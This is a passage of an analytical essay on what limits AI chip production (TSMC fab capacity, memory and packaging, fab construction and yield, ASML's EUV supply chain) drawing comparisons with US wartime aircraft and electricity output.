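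TSMC also plans to reuse old buildings. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, it intends to wind down production at two fabs that process wafers of an older, smaller size and use the space to support leading-edge work. Space is scarce because new machines need a clean room. Chiam and colleagues expect TSMC to remain short of 3 nm capacity for about two years, even though it is building new fabs.

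### Memory and packaging

More logic wafers are useless without more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The four largest AI chip designers bought about 66% of the world's HBM by value in 2024 and about 90% in 2025. Their purchases grew 2.6x, while the HBM market only doubled. Much of the difference probably came from US export controls, which cut off Chinese buyers. By the last quarter of 2025 the four designers were buying 97%, so there was almost no HBM left to redirect from other buyers.

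Memory makers could convert lines that make ordinary memory for phones and computers to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 25% fall in consumer device sales would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so converting all the freed capacity would raise HBM supply by only about 20 to 27%. They expect sales to fall by 10 to 15%, which would free about half as much, and think memory makers have already planned for that decline.

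Prices may also discourage memory makers from switching to HBM. The shortage has made ordinary memory about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, or more so. AI companies would probably have to offer higher prices in the next round of HBM contracts to get them to convert their lines.

Packaging is easier to expand. TSMC has converted an LCD screen factory into a packaging plant, and Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) forecasts that it will process 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026. If so, this one building could provide about 40% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. As in the engine plants of 1942, the building is reusable but most of the equipment has to be new.

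Analysts disagree about how scarce packaging capacity still is. Enverus calls it the main short-term bottleneck, and TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) says the shortage has persisted. Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is easing and that 3 nm wafers are now scarcer than packaging. Their view fits Epoch AI's data better, since the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% in early 2025 to 84% at the end of the year. TSMC's customers can also use other packaging companies or Intel's competing process.

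### Contracts and customers

AI companies also compete with customers who have already committed money. SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC* reports that Apple's purchase obligations, its commitments to buy from suppliers, grew from $8.7 billion to $71 billion. TSMC plans capacity with customers years ahead, and it has reason to keep phone makers as customers in case AI demand falls.

AI customers are getting priority. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 66% of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, while phones brought in 22%. Higher memory prices are also making phones more expensive. Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone sales would fall by more than 10% in 2026, although phone makers had ordered enough chips for slight growth. Any orders they cancel free wafers for AI chips. Still, the market is freeing capacity much more slowly than a government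 order could, given that the 1942 ban cut car production by 94% in its first year.

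## Building and qualifying a chip factory

AI companies can outbid phone makers for existing chip capacity, but once that runs out, chipmakers need new fabs. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). That makes three to five years, compared with an average of 31 months for American aircraft assembly plants in the 1940s.

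Wei had a reason to stress the difficulty, since he was answering a question about a possible new rival, but the dates of actual fabs mostly support the estimate. On TSMC's July call, Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years, but that includes developing a new manufacturing process, which a company adding a fab for an existing process can skip.

### From permits to full volume

The table lists the main stages. The months are rough, because chipmakers rarely publish dates for each stage.

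| Stage | What happens | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | Regulators approve emissions, water use and building plans | 6–24 |
| Shell | Crews lay foundations and put up the frame, floors and roof | 8–12 |
| Cleanroom and utilities | Crews fit air filters, power lines and pipes for pure water, gases and chemicals | 6–12 |
| Tool delivery and installation | Technicians move in, connect and test the machines | 6–12 |
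| Process matching | Engineers adjust the tools until each step gives the same result as in a fab that already works | 3–6 |
| First wafers | Test wafers go through every step | about 3 |
| Yield improvement | Engineers find and remove the causes of faulty chips | 6–12 for a copied process, 12–24 for a new one |
| Customer qualification | The chipmaker and its customers test chips for reliability | 3–9 |
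| Full volume | The company adds the remaining tools and raises output | 12–24 |

Many of these stages overlap. Crews can install tools in one part of a building while others are still fitting out the rest, and a fab usually sells chips long before it has all its tools.

The time needed for permits varies the most. In the United States, full federal environmental reviews took about 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits. Congress exempted many subsidized chip projects from these reviews in 2024. In Taiwan, the government prepares land, water and power in science parks before a chipmaker arrives.

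The cleanroom distinguishes a fab from an ordinary factory. A cubic foot of its air may hold at most 10 to 100 particles half a micrometer or wider, while ordinary indoor air can hold around a million. The floor must also resist vibration, because the machines print patterns a few nanometers across.

### Same company, different speeds

TSMC has built fabs at very different speeds. The table shows the months from the start of construction to the start of volume production, which comes well before a fab reaches full volume.

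| Fab | Construction began | First tools | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, first phase, Taiwan (5 nm) | January 2018 | early 2019 | April 2020 | 27 |
| TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto, Japan (older processes) | April 2022 | late 2023 | December 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab (4 nm) | April 2021 | December 2022 | late 2024 | about 43 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab (3 nm) | December 2022 | 2026 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) | about 56 |
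| Intel Ohio, first fab | September 2022 | – | 2030 or 2031 (planned in 2025) | about 90–110 |

The first Arizona fab took about 20 months to get its first tools, compared with 13 at Fab 18, and another 23 months to reach volume production, compared with 14. Slow permits and construction therefore explain only part of the gap.

Experienced workers probably explain much of the rest. In Taiwan, contractors move from one TSMC fab to the next, so their crews have usually done the same job before. In July 2023 TSMC postponed production in Arizona from 2024 to 2025 and sent technicians from Taiwan. It blamed a shortage of people who could install the equipment, which local unions disputed. The fab started volume production in late 2024, a little ahead of the revised schedule.

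Rules also slowed the work. Wei said in early 2025 that permits made each step take at least twice as long as in Taiwan. There were no local rules for such a plant, so TSMC had to help write 18,000 rules, at a cost of $35 million.

The Japanese fab suggests that building abroad doesn't have to take so long. Crews in Kumamoto worked around the clock and finished the building in under two years. But the fab makes older chips, which require fewer steps and no EUV machines, so it isn't a close comparison.

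TSMC's second Arizona fab will take more than a year longer than the first, even though it should have benefited from that experience. The reason is probably demand. TSMC first planned to start production there in 2026, postponed it to 2028, and then brought it forward as AI orders grew. In April 2026 TSMC expected volume production in the second half of 2027, and by October it had narrowed that to the third quarter, according to Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026), a Chinese transcript of the company's earnings call. The 56 months therefore include time when TSMC was not trying to finish quickly.

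Intel delayed its Ohio project when demand and money were both short. It announced two fabs near Columbus in January 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. It then struggled to find customers for its manufacturing business, lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and in February 2025 postponed the first fab to 2030 or 2031. The US government had promised grants, but Intel still had to pay for most of the project. In the 1940s the government usually took this financial risk for the aircraft companies.

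### Wartime buildings and cleanrooms

Wartime builders put up some factories in as little as 30 days. Albert Kahn's architecture firm, which designed nearly 100 million square feet of factory space during the war, favored large single-story buildings with widely spaced columns, which let materials move across the floor without obstruction. Many had locker rooms and cafeterias in the basement, and workers climbed stairs directly to their stations to avoid crossing the production floor.

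Builders also found ways to use less steel. For one Chrysler plant they switched to reinforced concrete and poured it into molds on wheels, known as "Trojan Horses". Once a section had set, they rolled the mold further along the building and reused it for the next.

Factories built with these methods still took longer than 30 days to start production. Even Willow Run, which Kahn's firm also designed, took 17 months from groundbreaking to its first bomber.

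Building the shell faster would not make a fab start quickly either. If TSMC could have put up an eight-month shell in one month, and nothing else changed, Fab 18 would have reached volume production after 20 months instead of 27, and the first Arizona fab after 36 instead of 43. The second Arizona fab is a clearer example, because its building was complete by April 2026, at least 15 months before volume production was planned to start.

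A finished cleanroom takes much longer to build than a shell. Some wartime engine plants had air conditioning and kept humidity at 50% to prevent rust, but a fab needs far cleaner air and many more pipes. In the first Arizona fab, construction accounted for almost half the time to volume production, even though crews could install tools before the whole building was ready. Construction can therefore delay chip production.

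### Building almost 20 fabs at once

TSMC is building more fabs at once than ever before. Cliff Hou, one of its senior executives, said in September 2026 that it was building or expanding 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, compared with four or five at a time in the past (박, 2026, *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*). His count matches the transcript of TSMC's October call, in which Wei gave a total of nearly 20 in the prepared remarks, although some reports of the call, including 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／擴大2奈米產能 魏哲家談美、日設廠進度* (2026), put the total at nearly 25.

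Some of the 13 plants in Taiwan are for advanced packaging rather than chip fabrication. TSMC described the 13 in July as a program for "the next several years", so construction of some may have barely begun.

Building fabs in parallel increases how many open each year but does not make any of them open sooner. If each fab takes three years to build, a company with six under construction, at evenly spaced stages, opens two a year. If it raises the number under construction to 18, it will eventually open six a year, but the first of the extra fabs will still take three years. The United States was in a similar position in 1941, when it had many new aircraft plants under way and almost none producing.

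The number of fabs probably overstates how much faster TSMC's capacity will grow. 박 reported that TSMC's forecast of its quarterly tool purchases rose to 1.25 times the December 2025 forecast in the first quarter of 2026, and to 1.9 times by July. That suggests TSMC will add about twice as much capacity as it had planned, even though it is building about four times as many fabs as it used to. Capacity for its newest process, 2 nm, will grow faster, partly because the process started recently. Wallstreetcn reported that TSMC expects its yearly 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027.

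Building many fabs at once also creates shortages that building one may not. Cailian Press's *台积电历史性扩张* (2026) reports that Hou named construction workers as the biggest constraint. A region with enough skilled crews for five fabs may not have enough for 13. Chipmaking tools are scarce too, as Wei acknowledged in June, according to Wang's *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (2026). A month later, TSMC's finance chief told investors that the company foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, which seems too optimistic given what Wei and Hou said.

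Some of the new fabs appear to be coming much faster than Wei estimated. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that the fab TSMC announced in October will start production in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC may have started preparing the site earlier, or it may be using a building planned for something else. Counting from a public announcement can therefore make the lag look too short, just as counting from Pearl Harbor does for aircraft.

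Some later fabs have no date. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for four or more fabs, but Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

### Why yield resists hurry

A fab with all its tools installed may still produce mostly faulty chips. A leading-edge wafer goes through roughly 1,000 steps over about three months. If each step leaves 99.9% of the chips undamaged, only 37% survive all 1,000. At 99.99% per step, 90% survive.

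The steps also affect each other. A film that is slightly too thick may pass inspection, then cause a short circuit hundreds of steps later when another layer goes on top. Engineers have to work backwards from the broken chip to the cause, which could be a dirty tool, a bad batch of chemicals, or two settings that work separately but not together. Then they change something and run more wafers to see whether it helped.

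If every correction took a full three-month run, a fab could test only four in a row each year. Engineers can learn faster by trying different settings on different wafers in the same batch, repeating only the steps they suspect, or moving test wafers to the front of every queue. But a full run is the only way to show that the whole process works. Some faults also appear only in volume production, because a problem that affects one wafer in 1,000 will probably not show up in a test of 25.

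Yield matters especially for AI chips because they are large. A simple formula for yield is:

yield = e^(−A × D)

Here *A* is the chip's area in square centimeters and *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter. The formula assumes that defects fall at random and that any defect ruins a chip. The table compares a small phone chip with an AI chip about the size of an H100.

| Defects per square centimeter | Yield, 1 cm² phone chip | Yield, 8 cm² AI chip |
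|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 82% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |

Cutting defects from 0.2 to 0.1 gives the fab about 10% more working phone chips but more than twice as many AI chips, with no new machines. In practice the difference is smaller, because designers include spare circuits and can switch off faulty parts of a large chip.

Copying a process is quicker than perfecting a new one. TSMC starts its newest process in Taiwan, close to its research staff, and takes it abroad later. This worked well in Arizona. A TSMC executive said in October 2024 that early yields there were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan, so low yield probably wasn't a major cause of the slow start in Arizona.

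Even with good yield, a fab has to test whether its chips will last before it begins volume sales, because a chip that works today may fail in a year. In a common reliability test, engineers run chips from several batches at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to imitate years of use. Customers then test the chips in their own servers. If a test reveals a manufacturing flaw, the fab has to correct it, make more wafers and test again. No one can rewire finished chips at scale, whereas wartime aircraft factories could deliver imperfect planes and leave the changes to modification centers.

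Experience in getting a chip factory working may matter more than the building itself. TSMC is discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the company would have to run any such factory itself, according to Wallstreetcn.

### How much could AI speed up chip production?

An engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has argued that even AI that could do all digital office work at ten times human speed would not speed up chip production much. This AI could plan construction, analyze defects and train technicians, but it would still have to wait for EUV machines, building work and test wafers.

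The engineer estimates that such AI would raise the growth rate of chip output by 20 to 30% over the next two to three years, so output of advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2% a year instead of 14%. After three years, output would be only about 8 to 11% higher than without the AI. The engineer expects humanoid robots to add little, because machines already do nearly everything in a modern fab except maintenance and repair.

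The engineer describes the estimate as a guess based on experience and does not calculate the 20 or 30% from the list of bottlenecks. The argument is also inconsistent about ASML's output, which it gives as about 65 EUV machines a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is much closer to the truth. Correcting this would not change the estimate, but it makes the tool shortage more severe than the quarterly figure suggests.

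A more serious weakness is that the estimate covers only two to three years, about as long as it takes to build a fab. Even a large improvement in construction would barely raise output in that time. If AI cut the time to build a fab from three years to two, most of the gain would come after that period.

The 14% baseline also looks too low. Output of 5 nm and 3 nm wafers grew about 1.5x in 2025, and TSMC has nearly doubled its planned tool purchases since then. The 14% forecast covers a wider range of chips, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but production has clearly responded to demand. AI that could do all office work would probably increase demand much further, and the engineer's estimate doesn't seem to allow for this.

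Robots could also matter more than the engineer expects. They might add little inside a fab, but they could help build one, and TSMC's biggest constraint is construction workers. Some of the physical limits are also less strict than they sound. The engineer points out that concrete takes about a month to reach full strength, but wartime builders continued building as soon as it had set.

How much AI could speed up yield improvement depends on whether it could learn more from each run. Suppose a fab needs six corrections in a row, each with 12 weeks of processing and 4 weeks of analysis. That takes 96 weeks. Instant analysis would reduce the total to 72 weeks. If AI also found the causes in three runs instead of six, the total would fall to 36 weeks. The engineer doubts that AI could simulate the process well enough to avoid test runs, and notes that existing sensors may miss the signals it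 would need. AI could still reduce the number of runs, even if it couldn't eliminate them.

The estimate is plausible for the first two years, when most new output will come from fabs already under construction. After that, it is probably too low, unless the supply of tools limits growth.

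## Chipmaking tools and the depth of the supply chain

A new fab cannot make chips until toolmakers supply its machines. The hardest machine to get is probably the EUV system, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it. In October 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Some customers had already asked about placing orders for 2030.

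ASML can't solve this just by hiring more people, because some of its own suppliers have no competitors either.

### From the chip back to the glass

Inside an EUV system, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a hot plasma that gives off EUV light. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses to shrink the pattern on a mask and project it onto the wafer. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 of these exposures.

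TSMC buys its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography systems from ASML. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, and the German company Trumpf makes the laser that drives it. The laser has more than 450,000 parts, many of them from Trumpf's own suppliers.

The mirrors come from Zeiss, another German company. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each layer a few nanometers thick, on a material that barely expands when it warms up. Very few companies make that material to the necessary standard.

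ASML assembles the EUV system near Eindhoven, tests it, takes it apart and ships it, then rebuilds and tests it again in the customer's fab. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that this takes many months. ASML had 5,100 suppliers in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*, and about 80% of its bill of materials comes from outside the company.

The rest of an AI chip has similar weak points. To make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), manufacturers thin memory chips, drill thousands of tiny holes through them, fill the holes with copper and stack the chips. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of working, only about 78% of 12-layer stacks will work.

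The packaged processor and memory sit on a substrate, a small circuit board that connects them to the server. The substrate contains an insulating film that comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. The substrate also needs a special glass cloth to keep it from warping. Data often travels between racks as light, which requires small lasers made on indium phosphide wafers.

| Input | Companies that make all or most of it | Main locations |
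|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| EUV systems | ASML | Netherlands |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | Germany |
| Lasers for EUV light sources | Trumpf | Germany |
| Blank masks for EUV | Hoya, AGC | Japan |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan |
| Insulating film for substrates | Ajinomoto | Japan |
| Low-expansion glass cloth for substrates | Nittobo | Japan |
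| Indium phosphide wafers | Sumitomo Electric, AXT, JX | Japan, China |

Having few suppliers doesn't always lead to a shortage. Ajinomoto can add film production much more easily than Zeiss can add mirror production. But when one of these companies falls behind, buyers have few or no alternatives.

### EUV output since 2019

EUV reached volume production in 2019, after about 20 years of development. The table shows the systems ASML recorded as sold each year up to 2025, followed by its plans. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from ASML's *Financial performance*, and the plans from its July 2026 results (ASML, 2026).

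| Year | EUV systems | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 26 | – |
| 2020 | 31 | 1.2x |
| 2021 | 42 | 1.4x |
| 2022 | 40 | 0.95x |
| 2023 | 53 | 1.3x |
| 2024 | 44 | 0.8x |
| 2025 | 48 | 1.1x |
| 2026 (expected) | about 65 | 1.5x |
| 2027 (planned) | about 85 | 1.3x |
| 2028 (under study in July) | about 110 | 1.3x |

The figures from 2026 onward exclude High-NA systems, a newer type that prints finer patterns. ASML sold four of these in 2025, so the 2026 multiplier compares 65 systems with the 44 others sold in 2025.

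From 2019 to 2025, EUV sales grew only 1.1x a year. If ASML reaches 110 systems in 2028, sales will have grown an average of 1.36x a year from 2025, doubling about every 27 months, while AI compute sold per quarter doubles every nine months. In October, ASML said it was looking for ways to exceed the July figure for 2028, but it didn't give a new number.

The machines are also getting faster. ASML raised the rated speed of its main model from 220 to 230 wafers an hour. It expects the next model to reach 260 and add to capacity around 2028, and a later version to reach 330 in 2031 (ASML, 2026). If all the systems sold in 2028 run at 260 wafers an hour, annual additions to printing capacity will have grown about 1.4x a year since 2025.

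Upgrading machines already in use is quicker still. Many upgrades are mostly software and need little downtime, according to the July interview published by ASML (2026). A 5% improvement to 100 machines adds as much capacity as five new ones and needs no new mirrors.

Like EUV machines, older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines are in short supply. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 patterned layers, and DUV machines print the 50 or so that don't need EUV. ASML expects to ship about 130 of its most advanced DUV machines in 2026, roughly the same as in 2025, and to increase output by 30% in 2027.

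### How many gigawatts of AI chips?

Patel used EUV output to estimate a ceiling on AI chip production. By this estimate, filling one gigawatt of data center capacity with Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. At 20 passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million EUV passes. The 5 nm and memory wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies around five passes per memory wafer.

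Patel assumes that one EUV system prints 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so:

systems per gigawatt = 2,000,000 / (75 × 0.9 × 8,760) ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to 3.5 systems, which can print the chips for one gigawatt in a year. The table divides different numbers of systems by 3.5, and also shows the results if the true requirement is 50% lower or 50% higher. It assumes that every EUV system is used only for AI chips.

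| EUV systems | Gigawatts a year at 1.75 systems each | At 3.5 | At 5.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65, output in 2026 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| 85, planned output in 2027 | 49 | 24 | 16 |
| 110, possible output in 2028 | 63 | 31 | 21 |
| 275, in use in early 2026 | 157 | 79 | 52 |
| 535, in use at the end of 2028 on ASML's July plan | 306 | 153 | 102 |
| 700, in use in 2030 on Patel's forecast | 400 | 200 | 133 |

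The first three rows show how much each year's new machines add to the ceiling, and the last three show the ceiling. The figure of 275 is the midpoint of Patel's range of 250 to 300, which fits the 284 systems ASML sold from 2019 to 2025.

Patel's main estimate, 200 gigawatts a year by 2030, is well above what any single company wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has talked about adding a gigawatt a week, or 52 a year. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each want about as much, and Elon Musk wants 100 a year in space. Together they would want about 256 gigawatts a year, more than the world's EUV systems could make chips for.

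The figure of 3.5 systems per gigawatt is probably too high for new machines. Patel deliberately ignored improvements in speed, and ASML's current model is rated at 230 wafers an hour, three times the assumed 75. Real output is lower than the rating because customers often use longer exposures and machines stop for maintenance. In 2019 ASML demonstrated just over 2,000 wafers a day under a customer's conditions on a model rated at 170 an hour, which is about half its rated speed. If the current model also runs at half its rating, one gigawatt needs about two systems.

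Figures for 2025 suggest the opposite. Enverus estimated that AI used 20 to 25% of EUV passes that year, equivalent to 55 to 69 of the 275 EUV systems. The world added about 13.3 million H100-equivalents, which would need 11 to 19 gigawatts, depending on how many were newer, more efficient chips. That implies three to six systems per gigawatt. The upper end is probably too high, because Enverus counts more than AI processors. Two to five systems per gigawatt seems plausible, so 200 gigawatts is at best a rough estimate.

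### When the ceiling would start to matter

The date when AI runs out of EUV capacity is easier to estimate than the number of gigawatts, because it depends on AI's share of EUV passes and not on the 3.5 figure. Under ASML's July plan, the number of systems in use grows about 1.25x a year through 2028. If AI's use of EUV doubles every year, slightly slower than its wafer use grew in 2025, its share of passes grows 1.6x a year. That share was 20 to 25% in 2025, so it would reach 100% in about three years.

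That agrees with Patel's expectation that ASML will become the main bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. The bottleneck would come sooner if a large share of EUV capacity still goes to phones and other products, and later if another shortage slows AI first.

After that, growth would depend on new machines and better chips. If the number of systems grows 1.25x a year and computing power per wafer also grows 1.25x, as it did in 2025, AI compute will grow about 1.6x a year, or somewhat more if the machines get faster. Growth would be down sharply from 2.5x a year, but AI compute would still double about every 19 months.

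To double the number of EUV systems in use within a year, ASML would have to ship about 275, more than four times as many as in 2026. Unlike American arms makers in the 1940s, chipmakers have few idle machines to draw on.

### Memory, packaging and older chips

Other limits are tighter than EUV for now. TSMC can make about 2 million 3 nm wafers a year, enough for about 36 gigawatts of Rubin chips if Nvidia got all of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can process roughly 18 million memory wafers of all types a year, enough for about 106 gigawatts. But most of that capacity is used for ordinary memory, and the companies would have to add drilling, stacking and testing equipment to convert it to HBM.

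Memory makers are buying more chipmaking tools in response to the memory shortage. ASML expects its revenue from them to grow 75% in 2026, compared with 25% from makers of advanced logic chips. HBM output should rise once memory makers have installed the machines and qualified the new lines.

Packaging has grown much faster than EUV output. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Patel describes CoWoS as a much simpler process with shorter lead times, and the packaging itself needs no EUV. Its growth shows that a sole or dominant supplier can expand quickly when the equipment it needs is fairly easy to get.

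Chipmakers could also avoid the EUV shortage by printing AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can work without EUV. Patel's interviewer suggested that this might add 50 to 100 gigawatts. Patel accepted that it could happen if compute became valuable enough, but argued that older chips lose more performance than their rated speed suggests. Each less dense chip does less of the computation, so more data has to travel between chips, which is slow and takes power.

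Patel said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran some AI models about 20 times faster than the earlier Hopper chips at a certain response speed. Both use the 5 nm generation, so the gap must come mostly from design, memory and networking. Designers could bring some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip, which makes the older 7 nm lines a more serious fallback than the 20-fold gap suggests. However, chips made on those lines would use more electricity for the same work, and TSMC is already sharing some of the lines' capacity with newer processes.

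### A bomber's parts and an AI chip's suppliers

A wartime bomber had about 165,000 parts, so complexity alone doesn't explain why EUV output grows slowly. The table compares the two supply chains by tracing one path back through each, starting with the supplier of a main component. The bomber's path goes through the machine tools used to make its engine, and the AI chip's path goes through the EUV laser.

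| | US bomber, 1940s | AI chip, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | about 165,000 in the plane | over 450,000 in one EUV system's laser |
| Tiers of suppliers | about 3: engines, machine tools, castings and bearings | about 5: TSMC, ASML, Cymer, Trumpf, Trumpf's suppliers |
| Sole suppliers in a row | usually none | 3: ASML, Cymer, Trumpf |
| Countries with important suppliers | mostly 1 | at least 6 |

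The number of sole suppliers matters more than the number of parts, which depends on whether a purchased module is counted as one part or as thousands. Suppose a machine needs ten scarce parts, and each part's only maker has an independent 90% chance of expanding on time. The chance that all ten do is 35%. If each part had two such makers, either of which could supply enough, the chance of having enough of all ten parts would be 90%.

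In 1941 dozens of American firms made machine tools, and many other metalworking firms could learn to make parts for them. When one company's design was essential, the government could arrange for others to build it, as car makers did with Pratt & Whitney's aircraft engines.

A license to build EUV systems would help much less. A licensee would still need mirrors from Zeiss, lasers from Trumpf, and people who know how to make the whole machine work. Patel notes that ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years to reach mass production. Patel expects China to have working EUV systems by 2030, but not to make many. A second supplier is therefore unlikely to raise world output much this decade.

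Because the chipmaking supply chain crosses borders, no single government can order all the suppliers to put one program first, as a wartime government could with nearly every company in its supply chain. The suppliers are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States, and any of those governments could restrict exports.

### Did fear of a slump hold back output?

ASML's slow growth may reflect past demand more than what its suppliers can do. Toolmakers have been through many booms and slumps, and Patel argues that most of them still don't believe the AI companies' forecasts. Nvidia plans for slightly less than its customers say they need, and suppliers further down the chain plan for even less.

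The delays also add up. If each of five tiers waits six months for firm orders before expanding, the last starts two and a half years after demand appears. A buyer who guaranteed orders to all five at once could save most of that time. The Defense Plant Corporation's advance orders for machine tools worked similarly.

ASML's record supports part of this argument. In November 2022 it planned capacity for 90 standard EUV systems a year by 2025 or 2026. Some chipmakers then postponed new fabs, and ASML sold 44 in 2025. Most of the gap was probably due to low demand rather than technical difficulty. But ASML had reason to be cautious, because about half of the planned capacity would have been idle if it had all been built by 2025.

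Customers could easily afford to take over that risk. By Patel's figures, the EUV systems needed to make a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center capacity costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the EUV systems would add only about 2% to that total, and the systems last many years.

Spending more can't expand the supply of skilled workers as much. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at Zeiss work on EUV optics, and describes the work as close to a craft that new employees need time to learn. Zeiss also needs its own special machines to polish and measure the mirrors.

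In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to put about €1.4 billion into its research, partly to speed up EUV, but volume production still took another seven years. That money was for finishing a new technology, and making more copies of a working machine should be quicker.

### What firm orders have achieved so far

Orders have already affected ASML's production plans. The company took €13.2 billion of orders in the last quarter of 2025, up from €5.4 billion the quarter before, and ended the year with a backlog worth more than a year's sales. It now expects to sell about 1.5 times as many standard EUV systems in 2026 as in 2025. By July 2026 it had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027 and many for 2028, and said these orders had prompted it to study the second 30% increase.

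ASML's expansion plans soon exceeded Patel's forecast. In March, Patel expected 80 systems in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, even with very aggressive expansion. Four months later, ASML was planning about 85 for 2027 and studying 110 for 2028.

This growth may have been easier to achieve than further growth will be. ASML intends to meet demand using its existing sites, without new cleanroom space, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). It is probably drawing on some of the capacity that it and its suppliers prepared after 2022. American wartime aircraft output also grew fastest while companies could still expand production in their older plants.

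Firm orders have also decided who gets scarce chips. Nvidia made non-cancellable commitments to TSMC earlier than Google or Amazon did. When Google asked for more in late 2025, TSMC could offer only about 5 to 10% extra for 2026, according to Patel. Nvidia's early orders secured it a larger share of that year's output but could do little to increase the total.

The shortage could shrink if customers change their minds. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that the shortage is based on forecasts, and that customers interested in ordering a machine for 2030 have not yet bought one. ASML has to commit money and staff well before delivery, so prepaid orders for 2029 and 2030 would be worth more than today's inquiries.

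Such guarantees could probably raise growth in ASML's output above 30% a year, but the effect would take time to show. If output grew 1.5x every year after 2026 instead of 1.3x, ASML would ship about 146 systems in 2028 instead of 110. The number of systems in use would be only 9% higher at the end of 2028 and 31% higher by the end of 2030.

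## Electric power and data centers, then and now

New AI chips also need buildings and electricity. War factories used a lot of electricity, and in 1942 some American planners expected shortages. The shortages never came, even though the government postponed many new power plants to save metal. From 1939 to 1944, US utilities increased generation by 79% while adding only 27% more capacity.

### Generation and capacity, 1939 to 1945

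Capacity is the most power a plant can produce at one moment, and generation is the energy it produces over time. A plant with a capacity of one gigawatt (GW) would generate 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) if it ran at full power all year.

The generation figures below come from *Production Indicators for Agricultural, Fishery, Mineral, and Manufactured Products* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2003). The capacity figures are year-end federal statistics for utilities. The last column is actual generation divided by what the plants would have produced at full power all year.

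| Year | Generation, billion kWh | Annual multiplier | Capacity, GW | Annual multiplier | Average use of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 127.6 | – | 38.9 | – | 37% |
| 1940 | 141.8 | 1.11x | 39.9 | 1.03x | 40% |
| 1941 | 164.8 | 1.16x | 42.4 | 1.06x | 44% |
| 1942 | 186.0 | 1.13x | 45.1 | 1.06x | 47% |
| 1943 | 217.8 | 1.17x | 48.0 | 1.06x | 52% |
| 1944 | 228.2 | 1.05x | 49.2 | 1.03x | 53% |
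| 1945 | 222.5 | 0.98x | 50.1 | 1.02x | 51% |

The table leaves out factories' own power plants, which supplied about a fifth of the country's electricity.

From 1940 to 1944, electricity generation grew 1.13x a year, doubling about every six years, while aircraft production by weight grew 2.5x a year, doubling every nine months. Generation could grow this slowly because arms production started small and most electricity customers were not making arms. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Use of Electric Energy*, industrial use of electricity doubled between 1939 and 1944, and use by metal producers grew 2.4-fold. Households also used 62% more, so the government did not have to take electricity from them the way it took cars.

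Aluminum smelters were the closest wartime equivalent of data centers, because they drew a lot of power day and night. At roughly 10 kWh a pound, the 1.8 billion pounds of aluminum made in 1943 would have taken about 7% of the country's electricity.

### How existing plants produced more

After the war, power engineers estimated that the extra load would have required about 34 GW of new capacity if plants had run no harder than in 1939. Utilities added only about 10 GW. The engineers attributed the difference to five changes.

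| Change | Capacity saved, GW |
|---|---|
| Factories running around the clock | 12.5 |
| Smaller reserves | 5 |
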